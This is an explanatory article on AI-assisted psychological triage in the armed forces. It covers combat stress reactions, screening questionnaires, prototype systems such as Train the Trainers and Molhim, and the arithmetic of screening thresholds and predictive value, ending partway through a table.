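# AI-Assisted Psychological Triage in the Military: Human Supervision, Escalation to Clinicians and Screening Errors

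## Combat stress, screening and triage

AI-assisted psychological triage uses software to question members of the armed forces about stress and early distress, score their answers, and suggest who needs care and how soon. Armies have done much of this work with paper questionnaires for decades. Newer tools can talk with the service member directly or coach the person who does. *Train the Trainers* (Yarlagadda, Bandara and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a prototype in which a soldier who has completed therapy and returned to duty supports a distressed comrade, while software rates the symptoms and advises whether to call in a clinician.

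The case for such tools starts with a shortage of specialists. American planners expect contested airspace to delay the evacuation of psychiatric patients and keep specialists from travelling between bases, and an enemy to disrupt the networks that telehealth needs. The Psychological Health Center of Excellence's *Guideline for Forward Management of Acute Mental Health Conditions* (2024), a US military handbook for medics and other staff without specialist training in mental health, is based on these expectations. A medic, or whoever is nearest, then has to do the first triage and distinguish between conditions that can look much the same.

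### Reaction, disorder, emergency

When a patrol comes under fire, most of its members will have pounding hearts, sweating hands and narrowed attention, and will go on doing their jobs. This reaction to danger is normal and partly useful. Lowery-Gionta, Matson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defining Acute Stress Reactions to support large scale combat operations* that hypervigilance helps soldiers make decisions in a conflict zone but disrupts their sleep once they are back somewhere safe.

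A combat stress reaction is a short-lived change in behaviour, emotion or function under operational stress, and is not itself a mental disorder. A patrol member who freezes and cannot return fire or follow an order is having one. A shaking comrade who can still function is not, even if the two have identical symptoms. Lowery-Gionta and colleagues use this loss of function as the criterion. They describe the reaction as involuntary, say it begins during the event or within hours of it, and expect it to recede over 72 hours.

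Terms for combat stress are inconsistent. Researchers mostly use "acute stress reaction". The US Department of Defense's *Maintenance of Psychological Health in Military Operations* (2011), which binds all the services, uses "combat and operational stress reaction" for a wider class, says none of these reactions is a diagnosable condition, and sets no time limit. The Military Health System reserves "combat stress" for acute battlefield reactions within that class. The World Health Organization listed acute stress reaction as a disorder in the tenth edition of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD) but as a normal response in the eleventh. Because the US military codes its medical records by the ICD, and the 2024 guideline takes its definition from the tenth edition, a soldier who freezes in combat can be recorded as having a disorder in one document but not in another. Software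 trained on such records inherits this inconsistency.

Estimates of how often soldiers freeze in combat are rough. In *Acute Stress Reaction in Combat*, Adler and Gutierrez (2022) asked combat veterans in a US Army division whether a combat event had ever overwhelmed them so much that they had difficulty functioning for a time. Of the 1,644 who answered, 98 said yes and 184 said maybe or not sure, a total of 17.2%, so most of that figure comes from people who were unsure. Nearly half of the 282 said the difficulty lasted under five minutes, 19.2% said more than a day, and 12.1% said long enough to raise the question of a disorder. In a company of 100 in heavy combat, these rates would mean about 17 soldiers with a possible reaction, three of whom struggle for more than a day and two for longer still. All of these figures rely on veterans' memories of moments that distort the sense of time.

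Diagnostic criteria distinguish a disorder from an expected stress reaction partly by how long symptoms last. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual (the DSM) defines acute stress disorder as at least nine of fourteen symptoms, lasting between three days and one month after a trauma, with marked distress or impaired function. The symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance, and dissociation, which is a sense of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) requires similar symptoms for more than a month. Depression requires low mood or loss of interest, along with other symptoms, for at least two weeks, and can be diagnosed without a trauma.

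An emergency can arise at any point on this timeline, whether in the first hour of a stress reaction or the third year of a depression, or in someone with no diagnosis, so a tool that correctly identifies "only a stress reaction" has not ruled one out. A U.S. Navy glossary defines an emergency as a sailor threatening, by words or actions, to harm himself, herself or others. Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, is also an emergency, since a person who hears commands or sees enemies in his own tent cannot judge what is safe.

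| | Usual course | Function | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reaction to danger | Fades as the danger passes | Intact | Rest, food, sleep |
| Combat stress reaction | Starts during the event or within hours; mostly gone by 72 hours | Impaired | Peer help, rest near the unit, a fresh look if it persists |
| Disorder | Acute stress disorder: 3 days to 1 month. PTSD: over 1 month. Depression: at least 2 weeks | Impaired, or marked distress | Assessment and treatment by a clinician |
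| Emergency | Any time | May look intact | Immediate safety measures and a clinician |

The time limits are the weakest part of this scheme. Under ICD-11, a soldier on his fifth day in a trench that takes fire daily can have symptoms for as long as the threat lasts and still be showing a normal response, though the symptoms usually ease within about a month. Under the DSM, the same soldier has acute stress disorder if he has nine symptoms and impaired function. Lowery-Gionta and colleagues advise an evaluation for other conditions after 72 hours, "especially in the absence of ongoing stressors", which is sensible but leaves it unclear whether this soldier should be evaluated. They also concede that a large war may produce more extreme or longer-lasting reactions than those on which current definitions are based.

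### Screening, triage and diagnosis

Screening means asking everyone in a group the same questions to find those who may need a proper assessment. Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and from whom. Diagnosis means establishing which condition, if any, the person has. In the US military, only licensed providers with clinical privileges may diagnose, and the Department of Defense explicitly bars enlisted specialists on its stress-control teams from doing so.

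Triage and diagnosis are separate tasks in practice. A soldier who is loading a rifle and talking about suicide needs triage within the minute, before any diagnosis, while one already diagnosed with mild, well-documented PTSD can perhaps wait a week. Under-triage, judging a case less urgent than it is, can leave a suicidal soldier at his post with a weapon. Over-triage, judging a case more urgent than it is, can use a scarce flight to send a frightened but healthy soldier to the rear, and the separation from his unit can itself make him worse.

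Medics have little established triage practice for acute stress reactions that software could automate. Lowery-Gionta and colleagues put a triage system for these reactions first among the gaps the field has to fill, and add that building one requires better knowledge of who recovers and how fast.

Standard questionnaires exist for screening. The PC-PTSD-5 asks five yes-or-no questions about how a traumatic event has affected a person over the past month, and three yeses suggest probable PTSD. The longer PCL-5 has the person rate 20 PTSD symptoms from 0 to 4, and clinicians use the total to gauge severity and track change. The PHQ-9 scores nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks from 0 to 3 each. A total of 10 or more counts as probable major depression. The Columbia suicide severity screener asks about suicidal thoughts, their intensity and suicidal behaviour. It has no cut-off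 score, because any yes calls for follow-up questions. A positive result on any of these tools shows only that a person needs assessment.

The Psychological Health Center of Excellence's minimum assessment consists of a few questions and observation of the person's dress, speech, eye contact and whether their thoughts connect. It does not include questionnaires. The center's example of a fictional infantryman, Specialist Miller, shows why layered assessment helps. In a short interview, he says he is worried about a partner who has stopped answering his calls. In a longer one, he says he sometimes wishes he were dead and has thought "seriously" about suicide. He then fills in a 24-item questionnaire and marks "never" on both questions about self-harm. Both answers could be honest if the thoughts came before the period the questions cover, but soldiers also have reasons to conceal such thoughts.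 Either way, a tool that relied only on the questionnaire would have missed his suicidal thoughts.

### Look-alikes, and the first 24 hours

Several conditions other than stress reactions and PTSD produce the same answers on screening forms. The *2025 Ranger Medic Handbook* (2025) tells medics to consider sleep deprivation when someone's behaviour changes suddenly, along with head injury, infection, low blood sugar, lack of oxygen, heat, cold, drugs (including the antimalarial mefloquine) and drug withdrawal. Four such conditions matter most for a screening tool.

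Concussion is the hardest condition to distinguish from a stress reaction, because a single blast can cause both. Dizziness, nausea, confusion and memory gaps occur in both, and in the weeks that follow, concussion and PTSD share poor sleep, irritability and trouble concentrating. The overlap may be smaller than it looks. Lowery-Gionta and colleagues cite a study of emergency department patients who had been in car crashes and did not need admission. Those with a blood marker of brain injury had no more psychological distress than those without it. Car crashes differ from blasts, however, and Lowery-Gionta and colleagues call for more research. In the field, the distinction depends on a history of a blow or explosion, a physical and cognitive examination, and danger signs such as repeated vomiting or a worsening headache, none of which stress questionnaires cover.

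Sleep loss can make a soldier screen positive for depression. After two weeks of night operations, a soldier might mark "nearly every day" on the PHQ-9 for poor sleep, tiredness and trouble concentrating, at three points each, and "several days" for poor appetite, at one point. His total of 10 reaches the cutoff for probable major depression, though he has reported no sadness or loss of interest. Several nights with no sleep at all can also cause confusion and even hallucinations, which look like psychosis. Once someone has checked for injury and danger, the best test is often to let the soldier sleep and ask again.

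Stimulants cause symptoms that resemble the anxious side of PTSD: a racing pulse, jumpiness, irritability, broken sleep and, with heavy use, suspicion of others. Withdrawal resembles depression. Specialist Miller drinks two or three energy drinks a day and has a childhood diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder that he never told the recruiters about. A screening tool without questions about caffeine or pills would attribute all his restlessness to worry.

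Grief also shares many symptoms with PTSD. A soldier whose friend has died may have unwanted images of the death, avoid the place where it happened, sleep badly, feel numb and blame himself. But grief centers on longing for the dead person, while PTSD centers on the danger. A soldier who watched the friend die can easily have both. The DSM allows a diagnosis of prolonged grief disorder in adults only after a year, so grief in a deployed unit will nearly always be too recent to count as a disorder, however high the screening score.

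A soldier who froze in a firefight could screen positive for PTSD on the PC-PTSD-5 the next day. If he had a nightmare that night, is trying not to think about the firefight, and jumps at noises, he would answer yes to three questions, which is the threshold for probable PTSD. The questions cover the past month, but the firefight was only a day ago. He cannot yet have PTSD or acute stress disorder, because both diagnoses require symptoms to last longer than a day.

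Counting more symptoms would not fix the result. Lowery-Gionta and colleagues find that acute stress reactions and acute stress disorder share dazed states, amnesia, low mood, sleep trouble, avoidance, hyperarousal, anger and a distorted sense of reality. Many of these symptoms also occur in PTSD. The symptoms more specific to acute stress reactions are confusion and physical symptoms such as trembling, nausea and headache, but concussion, heat and too much caffeine also produce these. A symptom count also leaves out how well the person is functioning, the one feature that separates a stress reaction from ordinary fear.

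A soldier's symptoms on the first day also don't predict much about how he will fare later. In the division survey, impairment cleared within three days in more than 85% of cases. Adler and Gutierrez know of no research that directly links an acute stress reaction to a later disorder. The nearest evidence comes from Israeli soldiers of the 1982 Lebanon War: those whom battalion surgeons had referred for a combat stress reaction had more PTSD one year and twenty years later. But the surgeons selected these men after the battle, so many may have been past the transient stage, and the group would not have included soldiers who froze and recovered within the hour. At 24 hours, it is more useful to ask whether the soldier is in danger or dangerous, whether he is injured, and what he can do at the moment. The symptom list is more informative on day three, and again after a month.

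### Who sees the soldier

In the United States, the first person to respond to a soldier's stress reaction is a fellow soldier, and soldiers acting on instinct respond in different ways. When Adler and Gutierrez asked those with a possible stress reaction what their unit had done at the time, about half said that someone had checked on them, 11.3% that the others did nothing, 6.0% that people yelled at them, and 3.9% that someone shook, hit or pushed them. According to *Management of Acute Stress Reactions in the Military*, civilian psychological first aid does not meet this need because it was not designed to get people performing again in the middle of a fight.

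The US uses iCOVER, a drill of 30 to 60 seconds for helping someone with an acute stress reaction, which units learn in about 90 minutes. *Crawl, walk, run*, a paper on resilience training, describes the steps. The helper identifies the person in trouble, connects by voice, eye contact and touch, offers commitment ("you are not alone"), verifies facts with simple questions, establishes the order of events (what happened, what is happening, what comes next), and requests action, such as loading ammunition or watching for threats. The drill adapts YaHaLOM, which the Israel Defense Forces launched in 2014. Trained soldiers know more about acute reactions, feel more confident in handling them and attach less stigma to them, but *Advances in time-sensitive assessment and intervention for acute stress reaction* cautions that such results measure competence and acceptability, and provide little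 evidence about later disorder or lasting recovery. It is unclear how well iCOVER would work in a large war, although Ukrainian medics have called the training relevant to the trenches.

The medic is the next source of help but has only limited training in mental health. The behavioural health staff come after the medic. A typical Army brigade of several thousand soldiers has one or two licensed officers (psychologists or social workers) and two to four enlisted technicians, who travel around its bases when travel is possible. They work from Role 2, a limited field facility that can hold patients who are expected to be fit for duty within 72 hours. Role 3 is the rear hospital, which has psychiatrists and often a restoration centre, where soldiers spend a few days to two weeks on sleep, rest and counselling. Chaplains work alongside the staff at all these levels. *Leveraging non-specialty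 personnel for mental health support in large-scale combat operations* (Katzovitz and Catanese, 2026) reviews 23 studies on what leaders, peers and medics can do when specialists cannot come, but does not grade the studies' quality.

Medical staff recommend whether someone should get a night's rest, change duties or be flown out, but the commander decides. The commander is outside the medical chain and has authority over it. A triage tool in a forward unit would therefore inform a decision that often belongs to someone who has no clinical training and has a mission to run.

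This chain reacts to trouble, but the US military also screens everyone who deploys. Service members fill in health questionnaires before they leave, around the time they return and about three to six months later, and a health care provider goes over the answers with them. Instruments like the PC-PTSD-5 are far better suited to the later rounds than to the morning after a firefight, when too little time has passed for the answers to mean what the questions were designed to capture.

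The guiding principle along the whole chain of care is to treat soldiers near their unit, early, simply, and with the expectation that they will return to duty. The older acronym for this is PIES (proximity, immediacy, expectancy, simplicity), and American doctrine now uses BICEPS, which adds brevity and contact with the unit. The Department of Defense requires units to manage stress reactions within the unit or as close to it as possible, and to call the help "psychological first aid" or something similar, so that nobody mistakes it for psychiatric treatment. The expectation of return is also meant to help soldiers see themselves as tired and frightened rather than ill. How well this approach works is still debated. It does not suit emergencies, and a soldier at serious risk of harming himself or others goes to Role 3 or beyond. Such evacuations are uncommon. In a study of US personnel in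 Iraq cited by the Psychological Health Center of Excellence, providers considered or recommended evacuation for about 4% of those who came to them with mental health problems.

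## AI tools for screening soldiers

An AI tool can be used at several points in this chain of care, from the health questionnaire before deployment to the hour after a firefight. What it can detect depends on its inputs, and the response depends on who reads its output. Risk models estimate a person's risk from existing records. Conversational screeners question the soldier directly. Advisory agents support a human helper, who talks to the soldier. Sensor tools look for signs of distress in speech or data from wearable devices.

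| Kind of tool | Takes in | Output goes to | Examples and their status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Medical and personnel records | Staff who contact the person | REACH VET (US veterans): in service. SAVES (US Air Force): pilot. SAFEGUARD (US Army): in preparation |
| Conversational screener | The soldier's own answers | The soldier, and possibly a clinician | Molhim (Saudi Arabia): prototype, demonstrated to ten soldiers. AI entry point for BRAVE (US): planned |
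| Advisory agent | A helper's observations | The helper | Train the Trainers (US): prototype, tested in part on written dialogues |
| Voice or wearable sensor | Speech, body measurements, movement | Clinicians, crisis-line staff or commanders | Speech markers of PTSD: research. Crisis-line voice analysis (US veterans): not yet deployed. Wearables: in development |

Only REACH VET is in routine use, and it covers people who have already left the forces.

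### Records, voices and wearable sensors

Risk models are the most developed of these tools. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has run REACH VET since 2017, according to Smith's *VA Lists Suicide Prevention, EHR Applications in AI Inventory* (2026), and staff contact the veterans it flags. For serving soldiers, the Military Health System's *Suicide prevention initiative SAFEGUARD intends to ‘connect warfighters with skills and support’* (2026) describes a plan to run the Army's existing suicide-risk models on current records and offer help to those with high scores. The Air Force has been piloting a similar system, SAVES, with the contractor Accenture Federal Services, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA includes directive for DOD to prioritize use of AI* (2025). These models can identify people who would never ask for help, but they cannot account for a recent event, such as a firefight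 the night before, until someone enters it in a record.

Social media posts are more recent and more candid than records. *Opportunities for Artificial Intelligence in Operational Medicine* (Rakhilin, Morris and colleagues, 2025), a review of military medicine, describes a language model that scans the posts of service members and veterans for signs of suicidal thinking. It had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 96%, and 64% of the people it flagged were true cases. This approach depends on people writing things online that they don't tell their doctors, and they may stop once they know the military is reading their posts.

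Voice analysis looks for distress in how a person speaks. Rakhilin and colleagues cite an algorithm from New York University's medical centre that detects PTSD from speech with 89% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret alone because, in a battalion where 10% of soldiers have PTSD, a tool that never flagged anyone would be 90% accurate. Lack of sleep and heavy caffeine use may also change how a soldier sounds, and overall accuracy does not show whether the algorithm can distinguish these effects from PTSD. The Department of Veterans Affairs plans to analyse the sound and wording of calls to its crisis line for signs of imminent suicide risk, though Smith lists the project as not yet deployed. The crisis line is a safer place to start because callers are already talking to a trained person.

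Wearable sensors record body measurements, location, movement and physical strain. Rakhilin and colleagues report that developers are adding AI to these sensors so that commanders can follow the health and readiness of their troops. A pulse reading is a weak test for a combat stress reaction because nearly everyone's heart pounds under fire. Movement might be more informative, since the criterion is loss of function and a soldier who freezes stops moving, but a soldier who has taken cover may also be still.

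### Train the Trainers: software that advises a comrade

The Train the Trainers prototype places a peer trainer between the soldier and the software. The peer trainer is a comrade who has recovered after treatment and volunteered for more training in how to recognise early distress, calm someone without acting as a therapist, and hand a case over. Yarlagadda and colleagues make him the system's human supervisor, but he is not a clinician and may not be able to catch its clinical errors.

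Suppose a machine-gunner stops eating after an ambush and snaps at everyone around him. The peer trainer sits down with him and talks. The gunner can refuse, and he never deals with the software himself. The peer trainer then consults a set of agents, which are programs that each use language models for one narrow job:

1. The assessment agent turns his observations into a severity band, with flags for particular risks and a sign of how uncertain the result is.
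2. The peer support agent suggests simple techniques, such as slow breathing, a short rest, or grounding, which means directing attention to the immediate surroundings.
3. The operational constraints agent takes account of the mission, the time available, communications, and access to medical help or evacuation.
4. The escalation agent helps him decide whether the gunner needs a medic, a remote consultation or evacuation, and drafts a summary for whoever takes over.
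5. The documentation agent writes a short record.

The peer trainer may ignore any of this advice, and he alone decides whether to escalate. The third step is risky because advice that already allows for the lack of a helicopter can be ambiguous. "Keep him with the unit" could mean that the gunner is in little danger or that nobody can fetch him, and the peer trainer needs to know which. A safer design would show the clinical urgency first and the practical options separately.

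Two more agents work outside live cases. One runs practice scenarios, and the other collects past outputs and the peer trainers' feedback so that developers can retrain the models between operations. This retraining could preserve mistakes. If the software rates a suicidal soldier as mildly stressed and the peer trainer misses the error, the case could enter the next round of training as a correct rating.

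The system sends the same prompt to fine-tuned versions of Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen, three language models that anyone can download. Fine-tuning means further training on examples of a particular task. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, compares their answers and writes a single recommendation with reasons. Yarlagadda and colleagues expect this to reduce the influence of any one model's errors, although models can share an error.

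The paper's one example of the reconciling step is a patient who has flashbacks of an accident and avoids driving and loud noises. Two models return PTSD and the third returns "Unknown". The reconciling model's output includes the caveats that the conversation does not establish how long ago the accident happened and that acute stress disorder would look similar in the first month. It still returns PTSD, partly because two of the three models agreed. Without a date, "Unknown" was the better answer. The reconciling model is also labeled as OpenAI's o3, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, so the example does not show the offline system working.

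Working offline is central to the design because a forward unit may have no network and a radio signal can give away its position. All the models are meant to run on local equipment, with a connection needed only for updates. Two techniques make them small enough to adapt and run. Quantisation stores each of the model's numbers in 4 bits to save memory. Low-rank adaptation keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share an inner dimension of 32. Training changes about 40 million of the 7.66 billion numbers, or 0.53%. It took just over eight minutes on one data-centre chip and used less than 8 gigabytes of memory. A powerful laptop could hold one such model, but the full system needs four.

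The published accuracy test covered a small part of this system. It appears to have used only one of the models, a version of Qwen with about 7 billion parameters, without the reconciling step. The data were 500 conversations between a psychiatrist and a patient, mostly written by language models to fit the diagnostic criteria, and each was labeled with one of five diagnoses. Yarlagadda and colleagues trained the model on 400 conversations, used 50 to monitor the training, and held back 50 for the test. The model named the right diagnosis in 44 of those 50, or 88%.

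All six of the model's errors were in cases of depression and PTSD, the two conditions in the set that matter most after combat. The model was right in all 35 cases of generalised anxiety, panic disorder and bipolar disorder, but in only 5 of 8 cases of depression and 4 of 7 of PTSD. These samples are too small to give precise accuracy rates. The 95% confidence interval for 4 of 7 runs from roughly 25% to 84%, so the model could miss three in four PTSD cases or fewer than one in five. Yarlagadda and colleagues attribute the weak results to overlapping symptoms and varied presentations, and take them as a reason for human oversight.

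More test cases of the same kind would not show how well the model would work in the field, because the task there is different. Every patient in the data had a disorder, so the test cannot show how often the model would diagnose a disorder in a tired, frightened or grieving soldier who has none. The labels also did not include combat stress reaction. The conversations contained a psychiatrist's questions, whereas the peer trainer would supply his own observations, perhaps typed in a hurry. The model also had to name a diagnosis, which the finished system is not supposed to do.

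Yarlagadda and colleagues did not test whether the system judges urgency correctly, recognises suicide risk or makes sound escalation decisions. No real soldiers took part as patients or peer trainers. The prototype shows that engineers can build such a system, but it provides almost no evidence that a unit could rely on it. The researchers name field data and trials with peer trainers as the next steps.

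### Molhim: an avatar that questions the soldier

Molhim is a lifelike avatar in traditional Saudi dress that talks with the soldier aloud in Arabic, with no human helper in the conversation. *Design and Evaluation of a Culturally Adapted Multimodal Virtual Agent* (Ozel, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which a team mostly from the Saudi Ministry of Defense developed with advice from therapists. The team intends it for screening and referral, and leaves diagnosis and treatment to clinicians.

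A session follows a fixed map of stages, which programmers call dialogue states:

1. The avatar greets the soldier and asks how he is feeling.
2. A safety check looks for acute distress or immediate danger.
3. The avatar explains the PCL-5 questionnaire on PTSD, which then appears on screen for the soldier to fill in.
4. The soldier can talk openly about his experiences.
5. The avatar leads a short grounding exercise.
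6. It sums up the conversation, suggests a next step or two, and closes.

If the safety check raises concern, the session switches to a crisis support state, in which the avatar stays calm and encourages the soldier to contact emergency services or someone he trusts. Therapists shaped much of the sequence. At their suggestion, the developers renamed the "risk assessment" a "safety check", let users skip the open talk and the grounding exercise, and added a way to stop after the questionnaire.

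Each time the soldier speaks, software transcribes his words, and a model describes his expression from a single webcam image. A language model receives both, along with the current state and a summary of the conversation. It writes the avatar's reply and chooses the next state from a short list of permitted ones. Limits on time and turns keep the conversation moving. The webcam description affects only that reply, and the system does not store the image. Ozel and colleagues have not validated this visual component and do not rely on it for clinical judgments.

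A fixed rule, not the language model, scores the PCL-5 by adding up the soldier's answers, for a total of up to 80. The same answers always produce the same score, and a clinician can check the sum by hand. The language model writes the recommendations that accompany the score in a report after the session, and comments on distorted patterns of thinking.

The language model also controls whether the session switches to crisis support, and an error there could lead to a death. If a soldier says, "I'm tired, it would be easier for everyone if I weren't around," the model has to classify this as a possible sign of suicide risk and select the crisis state. If it moves on to the questionnaire instead, the score will not reveal the risk, because the PCL-5 has no question about suicidal thoughts. A suicidal soldier with few PTSD symptoms could get a low score even when the total is calculated correctly.

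Molhim's avatar encourages the soldier to seek help, but the published design does not include an automatic alert to a clinician. Molhim also has a private mode that keeps no record of the session. This may make soldiers more willing to talk, but it leaves a clinician nothing to follow up if the soldier does not seek help.

In the pilot study, ten soldiers at a military health centre in Riyadh watched a therapist demonstrate Molhim but did not use it themselves, so the study did not test any of these mechanisms under real conditions. Ozel and colleagues chose this format to limit the risk of distress in early testing. The soldiers rated the system 4.12 out of 5 on average. They were most positive about continuing its development (4.50) and least positive about their own comfort while watching and the system's likely usefulness to other soldiers (3.80 each). Some found the avatar slow to respond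 and its Saudi dialect unconvincing.

Two of the ten reported discomfort, and the clinician noted signs of distress in two sessions, a fair number given that participants were only watching someone else's demonstration. The clinician saw no inappropriate responses from the avatar, but ten sessions without a failure are weak evidence that it is reliable. Even if it failed in one session in four on average, it would get through ten without a failure about 6% of the time. The study collected no diagnoses, so it cannot show how many cases of PTSD Molhim would find or miss. Ozel and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing it with clinicians' assessments.

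### BRAVE: a plan for AI at the front door

The American plan with the widest potential reach is also the vaguest. BRAVE (Behavioral Health Resources and Virtual Experience) is a video service through which US service members see human therapists and prescribers. It opened in November 2022 and operates at 84 locations. The Defense Health Agency's *The BRAVE programs prompt arrival aids the NCR* (2026) reports 9,744 appointments in 2023 and 49,724 in 2025.

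In January 2026 the Army announced that the next phase of BRAVE would use AI. The only account of what the AI would do comes from Lieutenant General Mary Izaguirre, the Army's Surgeon General. *BRAVE AI integrations to advance mental health care for Soldiers, Families* (Taylor, 2026) quotes her as saying, "If we can leverage AI to be that entryway, and then triage". Human staff would then have more time for the patients who need them. The announcement does not name a product, a start date or a test, or say whether the AI would question patients or only sort their requests.

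The AI step was apparently still a plan in the summer of 2026. In July, the Defense Health Agency told service members to ask their local clinic about BRAVE or phone the programme. It described their appointments as virtual meetings with licensed providers and did not mention AI. A guidebook to military mental health services, summarised in EIN Presswire's *Military Health System releases “Mental Health Guidebook”*, also presents BRAVE as a video service.

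BRAVE is for patients who need less intensive care and monitoring, while local clinics keep the acute cases. An automated entry point would have to separate the two groups. If it sent a suicidal sergeant to the queue for weekly video therapy, it would under-triage him at the first step, possibly before any clinician knew about him.

Military clinics already sort patients through a workflow called Targeted Care, in which a preliminary assessment directs each person to individual therapy, a group or non-clinical support such as counselling. The Military Health System's *Targeted Care for Mental Health Issues Rolling Out Across Department of Defense* (2024) reports a six-month pilot at ten clinics in 2023, followed by a wider rollout. An AI tool for BRAVE should therefore be shown to sort patients at least as safely as this workflow, or to reach people whom the workflow does not.

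The Defense Health Agency uses AI in its clinics to write notes, not to decide who needs care. After a pilot with about 400 providers in late 2025, it began introducing software that listens to appointments and drafts the clinical record, according to *Leveraging technology to support all warfighters through ambient listening*, from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The patient has to consent, and the provider reviews and signs the note. In DVIDS's *Defense Health Network Central rolls out ambient listening technology* (2026), a military psychiatrist says the write-up of a first appointment used to take him 30 to 45 minutes and now takes five to ten. This is only one clinician's estimate, and a paediatrician at the same hospital says the tool does not always save time.

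### The case for using AI

The case for AI is strongest where the alternative is no assessment. According to the Defense Health Agency, about 17.6% of active-duty service members have a psychological health concern. In a brigade of 4,000, that is about 700 people, served by one or two licensed officers and a few technicians. One officer interviewing every soldier for 20 minutes would need more than 1,300 hours, or about 33 working weeks, before treating anyone. Software can question the whole brigade in a day. By this argument, critics should compare a tool with no assessment rather than with a careful psychiatrist, since most of these soldiers will not see one.

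Even a medic who is present may not step in. Researchers at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research interviewed forward-deployed Army medics in 2019 and found that the medics saw depression, anxiety and sleep problems in soldiers but felt unprepared to help. Many feared making things worse and "often chose not to engage", one of the researchers says in DVIDS's *Joint force efforts expand BH GEAR training for front-line support*. A tool that gave these medics a list of questions and a clear next step could prompt them to talk with soldiers instead of avoiding the problem, even if its advice were unremarkable.

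Long waits for care are another argument for screening tools. At Misawa Air Base in northern Japan, remote care through BRAVE cut the wait for a first appointment from 32 days to five for an isolated Army unit, according to the Defense Health Agency's *BRAVE virtual mental health helps all service members get therapy* (2025). Elsewhere, some of the delay comes from poor sorting. The head of the Air Force's Targeted Care programme complains in the Military Health System's *Targeted Care Pilot Aims to Match Demand for Mental Health Care* (2023) that understaffed clinics accept both clinical and non-clinical problems. If a tool could send people with budgeting problems to a financial counsellor, patients with depression might get appointments sooner.

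Stigma keeps some soldiers from seeking care even when a clinician is available. Some airmen hesitate to use the mental health clinic on their base. At Misawa, some clinic staff avoid local care because they work closely with the providers they would have to see. Talking to a chatbot avoids gossip within the unit, and some people do confide in one. In *I once made my VA therapist cry* (2026), Elliott, an Iraq veteran, writes that talking to a chatbot began as a diversion and became a way to confess what he had seen and done in the war. But an American Legion official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) says that members are largely hesitant about AI and would not want to lose the human element.

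In 2025, the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua reported that Ukraine had a critical shortage of specialists and that stigma obscured the true number of cases. It presented AI as a cheaper alternative available at any hour. The systems it described include civilian chatbots and research projects, among them a test for faked PTSD symptoms, so the article is better evidence of demand than of military use. It also shows that a tool for a country at war would have to handle exaggerated symptoms as well as hidden ones.

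Much of this case supports remote or better-organised care, with or without AI. At Misawa, human therapists on video shortened the wait, and patients liked the anonymity of seeing a clinician from outside their own base. The Walter Reed researchers responded to the medics' lack of confidence with BH GEAR, a six-to-eight-hour course on recognising distress, offering simple help and knowing when to refer someone. DVIDS reports that soldiers without earlier mental health training gained knowledge and confidence from the course, but the study did not establish whether their comrades recovered better.

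Video therapy doesn't work without a network connection, and a trained medic can be killed or busy with the wounded. Offline software has its clearest advantage in these situations, which Train the Trainers is aimed at. Errors there are also the hardest to correct, because the specialist who might notice them is out of reach. Mistakes are easier to catch behind the lines, but every soldier the software flags needs an appointment with the same few clinicians. If it flagged another 200 soldiers in the brigade of 4,000, assessing each for 45 minutes would take one officer almost four weeks.

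## Screening thresholds and the meaning of a positive result

How many soldiers a tool flags and how many of them are true cases both depend on how common the condition is in the unit, how accurate the tool is, and where someone has set its threshold. The threshold is the score or estimated risk at which the tool flags a person.

### From accuracy to predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Neither figure gives a soldier who has just screened positive the chance that he is actually ill. That chance is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases. If p is the proportion of the group with the condition, then:

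positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The top line is the proportion of the group that the tool flags correctly. The bottom line adds the false alarms.

In a hypothetical brigade of 4,000 soldiers, 320 (8%) have PTSD, and the screening tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85. The tool flags 272 of the 320 and misses 48. It also flags 15% of the 3,680 soldiers without PTSD, which makes 552 false positives. Of the 824 soldiers flagged, only 272 (33%) have PTSD, even though the tool correctly classifies 85% of soldiers with PTSD and 85% of those without it. Most positive results are wrong because soldiers without PTSD outnumber those with it by more than eleven to one.

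A positive result raises a soldier's probability of PTSD from 8% to 33%, which is a good reason to assess him but a poor reason to take him off duty. A negative result lowers the probability to 1.5%, but 48 soldiers with PTSD were falsely reassured by one, and soldiers who conceal their symptoms would add to that number.

A positive result is much less likely to be correct when the event is rare. Suppose that 20 soldiers in the brigade attempt suicide in a year, and that a tool predicts attempts with a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.95. It flags 10 of the 20 soldiers who attempt suicide and 199 of the 3,980 who do not, so only 10 of 209 flags, or 4.8%, are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the tool would need a specificity of 99.75% at the same sensitivity.

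Triage also concerns the next few hours or weeks rather than the next year, and an average month has fewer than two of the 20 attempts. A tool with the same accuracy over 30 days would flag about 200 soldiers each month and catch, on average, less than one attempt.

### Setting the threshold

Lowering a threshold catches more cases and raises more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let r be the probability that a particular soldier is a true case. Leaving him unflagged has an expected cost of r × C(miss), and flagging him has an expected cost of (1 − r) × C(false alarm). Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

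(1 − r) × C(false alarm) < r × C(miss)

Solving for r gives the threshold:

r > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool should flag any soldier whose probability of being ill is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. It would then flag a soldier who is 95% likely to be fine. A 50% threshold would be appropriate only if a missed case were no worse than an unnecessary appointment, though the lower threshold may look absurd to a commander.

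The PC-PTSD-5, the screen with five yes-or-no questions, provides real figures to try this on. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Acceptability of the Primary Care Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Screen* compared its results with full diagnostic interviews in 396 US veterans, 68 of whom had PTSD. If the questionnaire were equally accurate in the invented brigade, the results would be:

| Yeses needed | Soldiers flagged | True cases | False alarms | Cases missed | Positive predictive value |
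|---|---|---|---|---|---|
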